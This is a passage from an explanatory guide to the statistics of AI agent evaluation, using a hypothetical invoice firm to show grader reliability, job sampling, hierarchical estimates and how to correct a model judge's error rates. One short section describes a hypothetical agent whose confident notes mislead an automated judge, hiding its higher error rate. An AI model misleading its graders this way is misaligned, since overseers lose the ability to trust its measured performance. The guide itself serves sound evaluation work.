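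Independent readers matter most for such judgements. They could each classify the events in a log before seeing the evaluators' conclusions, and then debate their differences, as Moss proposed for portfolios. Their separate classifications would show how much the analysis depends on who did it. Kapoor and colleagues admit, for example, that blaming the OpenClaw crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call. A reader who cares about the whole system, including the scaffold, might count the crash as a second avoidable intervention. Readers can debate that classification using the logs, but only more runs would show how often the software crashes.

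## Planning tasks, runs and graders to improve both properties

An evaluator who can afford more than one run has to decide whether to spend the money on more tasks, more runs of each task or more graders. The invoice firm faces this choice when it tests six candidate agents on its month-end jobs. All the firm's figures below are invented.

### Defining the claim and drawing the jobs

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they cannot. "The agent books 90% of our invoices correctly" is a claim about a criterion, and the firm needs only this claim to decide whether to buy the agent. To support a claim about a construct, such as "The agent has sound accounting judgement", the firm would also have to show that its jobs cover that judgement and that nothing else explains the scores.

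Many benchmark makers leave this step unfinished. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% of the papers presented some evidence of construct validity. These shares are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52.

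The choice of tasks matters as much as the definition. In the same review, 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their tasks from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. The firm would have a similar problem if it used the clean invoices from its training manual.

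Instead, it draws jobs at random from last year's records, separately for each type of job. Disputed invoices are only 5% of its work, but it makes them a quarter of the test to see how the agents handle them. An agent that scores 90% on ordinary jobs and 40% on disputes averages 77.5% on this test. Weighted by how often each type occurs, the agent's score is 87.5%, which is the figure to compare with the 90% in the claim.

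A program can check the final ledger, but not whether the agent was right to query a bill or whether its email to the supplier was clear. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators who automate grading are tempted to measure whatever a machine can score. *Measurement Without Validity*, by William Caban, gives an extreme example. A program that grades answers about the capital of France by searching for the word "Paris" would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

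The firm therefore has accountants grade each job from 0 to 1 and reports the program's result separately, so a polite email can't offset a wrong entry. It also runs an agent that does nothing, as Zhu and colleagues did with τ-bench, to find jobs where inaction earns credit.

### What 80 gradings can buy

In a pilot, two accountants grade all six agents on ten jobs. The firm uses the grades to estimate the four variances in the generalizability formula:

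- system: 0.010, from real differences between agents
- system×task: 0.060, from agents doing unusually well or badly on particular jobs
- system×grader: 0.002, from accountants' preferences for particular agents
- residual: 0.080, from everything else, including disagreements about single pieces of work

The firm can afford 80 gradings per agent for the main test. The table compares a smaller test of 20 gradings with three ways to use the 80. In each design, an agent does every job once and every accountant grades all of the work.

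| Jobs × accountants | System×task error | System×grader error | Residual error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.53 |
| 20 × 4 | 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.69 |
| 80 × 1 | 0.00075 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.73 |
| 40 × 2 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.74 |

Adding three accountants to the smallest test cuts two of the errors to a quarter of their size but leaves the error from the choice of jobs (the system×task error) at 0.0030. Even with infinitely many accountants, reliability could not exceed 0.77 with 20 jobs. Adding 60 jobs instead reduces the system×task error to 0.00075. One accountant's preferences then account for more than half of the remaining error and would limit reliability to 0.83 however many jobs the firm added.

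Using 40 jobs and two accountants reduces both errors and gives the highest figure. That figure is barely higher than the one for 80 jobs and one accountant, but having two accountants also lets the firm see where they disagree.

If the firm can run 80 jobs and has four accountants, a better design is to have each accountant grade all six agents on a different set of 20 jobs. This still takes 80 gradings per agent, but it divides the system×task error by 80 and the system×grader error by four, so reliability rises to 0.82. A severe accountant doesn't distort the ranking, because the same accountant grades all six agents on any given job. However, no two accountants grade the same work, so the firm needs some overlapping jobs, or the pilot, to measure their agreement.

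Even at a reliability of 0.74, the difference between two agents' scores is quite uncertain. With 40 jobs and two accountants, its 95% interval extends about 16 percentage points either way. To reach a reliability of 0.90 with four accountants grading separate sets, the firm would need about 230 jobs. Giving the accountants clearer instructions might be cheaper than adding jobs and accountants, if it reduced the residual variance.

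The firm also can't predict the final reliability precisely from the pilot, because the pilot includes only six agents. Even if the firm measured each agent perfectly, the 95% interval for the variance between agents would run from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. With the other variances fixed, the reliability of the 40 × 2 design could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.95. The firm can still choose between designs, because the one with the smallest total error has the highest reliability whatever the variance between agents.

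### Separating a bad run from a weak agent

With one run per job, the 0.060 for system×task combines lasting weaknesses with run-to-run luck. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that no statistical method can separate the two afterwards, so the evaluator has to plan repeated runs in advance.

The firm has each agent repeat the pilot jobs, with the same accountants grading both runs. Most of the 0.060 reflects lasting weaknesses if an agent usually fails the same jobs again, and luck if it fails different ones.

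The result affects how much repeated runs would improve reliability in the main test. Suppose that luck accounts for 0.040 of the 0.060. In the design with 40 jobs and two accountants, the firm could have each agent do every job twice and give each accountant a different run to grade. It would still pay for 80 gradings per agent, but luck would average out over 80 runs instead of 40, and reliability would rise from 0.74 to 0.77. If luck accounted for only 0.010, reliability would rise to 0.75. With this design, the firm could no longer directly measure how well the accountants agree on those jobs, since a difference between two grades could come from either the accountants or the runs.

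For ranking agents, running a new job is always at least as useful as rerunning an old one if the two cost the same, because it reduces the error from luck by as much and also reduces the error from the choice of jobs. Repeated runs are worthwhile when new jobs are expensive to prepare, or when the firm wants to know how consistent an agent is.

### When jobs and gradings have different prices

So far only gradings have cost money. Suppose instead that each job costs $100 per agent to prepare and run, each grading costs $50, and the firm can spend $6,000 per agent. The 80 jobs with one accountant would now cost $12,000. The firm can afford these designs, again with every accountant grading all of the work:

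| Accountants | Jobs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.69 |

Having four accountants grade each of 20 jobs was the worst way to use 80 gradings, but it is now almost as good as the best option. Each job is expensive to obtain, so it makes sense to grade it more than once. The differences between using two, three and four accountants are so small that the firm could choose the number that suits its staff.

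Model judges could shift the balance further. If each model grading cost $1, the firm could have ten judges grade 54 jobs for less than $6,000. Reliability would be about 0.87 if the four variances stayed the same, but the firm would have to estimate them again for the model judges. The coefficient also wouldn't reveal a bias that all ten judges share.

### Forty particular jobs, or jobs like them

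Before the firm calculates error bars, it has to decide whether it wants to measure accuracy on these 40 jobs or on the larger set they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency NIST released in February 2026, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

Suppose an agent gets the same 30 of the 40 jobs right on every run. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 75%. But the estimate of its accuracy on similar jobs has a standard error of about 7 points, because another sample of 40 might have included more jobs it can't do. Repeating the same jobs wouldn't reduce that error.

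Evaluators often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of an agent's results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST found that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population, so the choice of measure can change a conclusion. The firm should report generalized accuracy because it will use its agent on next year's invoices.

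NIST also fitted generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These mixed models estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. When their assumptions hold, they often give narrower intervals than simple averages do.

They can also reveal differences that an average hides. On two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments, a group of models averaged roughly 83%. Compared with the logic questions, the models answered each table question more consistently from run to run, but their results varied more between questions. In the firm's test, that pattern would mean the agents had lasting weaknesses on particular jobs.

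### Borrowing information between types of job

The firm also wants to know how well each agent handles each type of job, but it has very few results for some types. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software from the UK's AI Security Institute for such data. The framework uses hierarchical models, which account for runs being grouped by job, jobs being grouped by type, and several agents attempting the same jobs.

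Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of all jobs and on all three of its foreign-currency jobs. A separate analysis of that type would estimate a success rate of 100%. Ignoring types altogether would give 60%. A hierarchical model gives something in between, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simplified form, the estimate is

overall rate + *w* × (rate for this type − overall rate)

where *w* = V(types) / [V(types) + V(one job)/*n*]

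V(types) is the variance in the agent's true success rate between job types, V(one job) is the variance of a single result, and *n* is the number of jobs of this type. If these variances are 0.01 and 0.24, *w* is 0.11 for three jobs and the estimate is 64%. If the agent had succeeded on 30 out of 30 jobs, *w* would be 0.56 and the estimate 82%.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend this approach especially when an evaluation has fewer than 20 results, where ordinary tests become unreliable. A Bayesian version also gives a probability for each possible success rate, which helps when a developer has set a threshold, such as treating a score above 25% on a dangerous task as a concern. The developer can then report the probability that the true rate exceeds 25%, instead of treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky.

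The method requires the evaluator to choose prior distributions, which describe what rates are plausible before seeing the data and matter most when there are few results. Someone also has to check that the software has fitted the model properly. Luettgau and colleagues include a non-Bayesian hierarchical option for evaluators who don't want to use prior knowledge.

Pooling can also hide a real exception. If an agent fails all three of its foreign-currency jobs because it always converts in the wrong direction, the statistical model will at first attribute much of the failure to chance. The firm should read the records of those three jobs as well as the estimate.

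### Correcting a model judge

After choosing an agent, the firm uses a model judge to flag completed jobs that contain a serious error. To find out how often the judge is right, the accountants label a sample of jobs without seeing its verdicts. The judge's sensitivity, the share of bad jobs it flags, is 0.80. Its specificity, the share of good jobs it does not flag, is 0.95.

The judge flags some bad jobs correctly and some good jobs by mistake:

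flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 12% of jobs, the estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 9.3%. If it flags 6%, the estimate is only 1.3%. Halving the flagged rate cuts the estimate by a factor of seven because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5% of jobs even if all were good. A flagged rate below 5% would give a negative estimate, a sign that the true rate is low or the specificity is wrong.

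At low rates, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. With 6% flagged, lowering specificity from 0.95 to 0.94 would reduce the estimate from 1.3% to zero, while raising it to 0.96 would double the estimate to 2.6%.

Suppose the judge has examined 1,000 jobs, and the two error rates come from 50 bad and 200 good jobs that the accountants labelled. The approximate 95% intervals are then 5% to 14% around the 9.3% estimate and 0% to 6% around the 1.3% estimate. Having the judge examine 10,000 jobs would narrow the first interval only from 4.7 to 4.0 points either way, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Labelling four times as many jobs instead would narrow it to 3.3 points either way. These intervals assume the accountants' labels are correct, so errors in the labels would add uncertainty.

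The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the jobs it examines as on the labelled sample. Suppose the firm tries a new agent whose confident notes mislead the judge, so that sensitivity falls to 0.60. The new agent makes serious errors in 12% of jobs, compared with 9.3% for the old one. The judge flags 11.6% of the new agent's work, and the correction based on the old error rates gives 8.8%. The new agent therefore looks slightly better than the old one, although it makes over a quarter more serious errors. The Center for AI Safety's judge of freelance work had a similar problem when it accepted far more of the newer models' work than people did.

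To guard against this, the accountants can label separate random samples of the new agent's flagged and unflagged jobs. For the old agent, such samples might show serious errors in 62% of the flagged jobs and 2.1% of the unflagged ones. With 12% of jobs flagged, the estimated true rate is 0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.021, or 9.3%. This calculation uses each agent's own error rates, so each agent needs new labels. The unflagged sample has to be large, because errors in it are rare and each one has a large effect on the estimate.

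The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

### Comparing scores with later outcomes

To gather criterion evidence, the firm could have all six agents process live invoices for three months in separate copies of the ledger, while accountants keep the real books. It would then compare each agent's entries with the audited accounts. The auditors shouldn't know the test scores. The trial should include the agents that did badly on the test, because otherwise the firm couldn't tell whether it was right to reject them.

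Six agents are too few to estimate the correlation between test scores and outcomes precisely. If the observed correlation were 0.7, its 95% interval would run from about −0.26 to 0.96. The firm could learn more by comparing one agent's test and live results across 30 types of job. If those also had a correlation of 0.7, the interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.85. That would support using the test to decide which jobs to give the agent, but not to choose between agents.

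Comparing the test with other bookkeeping benchmarks is cheaper, but the result is harder to interpret. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard and found that standard factor models, which look for abilities shared by several benchmarks, tended to recover a proxy for model size. Two bookkeeping tests might therefore correlate only because larger models do better on both. Kearns' own statistical model, which lets size influence several abilities and allows for measurement error, predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an approach based on scaling laws.

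### Can an evaluator multiply validities?

A test can go wrong in its tasks, its simulated users and its grading. Caban proposes a formula for their combined effect:

total validity ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

*V*₁ describes how well the tasks match the intended ones, *V*₂ how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and *V*₃ how well the graders agree with an independent reference. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, total validity could be at most 0.42. Caban calls the formula a heuristic, not a proved theorem. The argument for it assumes that failures at the three stages are independent.

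That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose, to make the idea concrete, that each value is the share of 100 jobs on which a stage works properly, and that a job's score is valid only if all three stages work. The number of valid scores then depends on where the failures fall:

| Where the failures fall | Jobs with valid scores |
|---|---|
| On the same jobs as far as possible | 70 |
| Independently | 42 |
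| On different jobs | 25 |

The product is therefore not an upper limit in general. In this example, the only guaranteed upper limit is 70, the value for the weakest stage. Caban argues that the product remains an upper limit even when one company's models write the tasks, play the users and grade the results. But shared weaknesses could make the stages fail on the same jobs, which would put the total above the product. He is right to warn that values measured on other tests may be too high for such a test, but multiplying them would not correct that error.

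Errors can also cancel in an average. If simulated customers raise an agent's success rate by eight points and a harsh judge lowers it by eight, the average will be right even though many individual scores are wrong. The three values are also different kinds of number (an overlap between sets of tasks, a correlation and an agreement coefficient), so their product may not measure validity.

Caban doesn't calculate a total for any existing benchmark, because *V*₃ is undefined for benchmarks graded by a single fixed program and unpublished for the remaining one. For τ-bench, he also bases *V*₁ on the airline tasks but *V*₂ on the shop tasks.

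The formula is still a useful reminder to check all three stages. To measure their combined effect, the firm could run the agent on 50 new jobs, with real suppliers answering its questions and accountants grading the work. It could then compare these grades with the scores from the ordinary test. The comparison would include any errors that coincide or cancel, so the firm would not need to assume independence.

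### What to report

NIST has also drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, known as AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guide builds on this draft but leaves evaluations of agents out of its scope, so the firm has to adapt the advice. Its report could include:

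- **The claim:** which agent, with which tools, can do which jobs under what supervision. If the firm tested no payroll jobs, it should state that the claim excludes payroll.
- **The jobs:** how the firm drew them, how many it used of each type, and how it weighted them.
- **The scores:** the program's results and the accountants' grades, with intervals for new jobs as well as for the jobs in the test.
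- **The grading:** how many accountants graded each job, how often each passed the work, and how far they agreed after correction for chance, before any discussion.
- **The judge:** its sensitivity and specificity, how many labelled jobs they come from, and which agent did those jobs.
- **The exclusions:** any crashed runs or cheating, with the scores under other reasonable rules.

Bean and colleagues suggest publishing a completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item. In their review, only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

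Papers are also inconsistent in reporting agreement between graders. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluation, and 26 of them (47%) gave no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so this percentage isn't an estimate for the whole field. Five of the 26 did no grading that could have produced such a statistic, and without them the figure is 21 of 50, or 42%. Some of the other 21 graded with fixed programs, which need to be compared with human judgement rather than measured for agreement between graders.

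The count is fairly dependable. Caban and three language models coded the papers separately, and their agreement on which statistic a paper reported had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. His broader finding, that about 80% of the papers reported an unsuitable or incomplete measure of agreement, or none at all, is much less certain. Alpha was only 0.55 for whether a paper had used its statistic correctly, and the four coders' estimates ranged from 61% to 84%.

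Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for grading that decides whether a system goes into use, and 0.67, a figure from Krippendorff's guidance, for exploratory work. He cites a study by Jafari and colleagues (2026) in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Their alpha was −0.20, which means they agreed less than would be expected by chance. Caban concludes that evaluators who find such low agreement should define more precisely what they want to measure instead of lowering the threshold.
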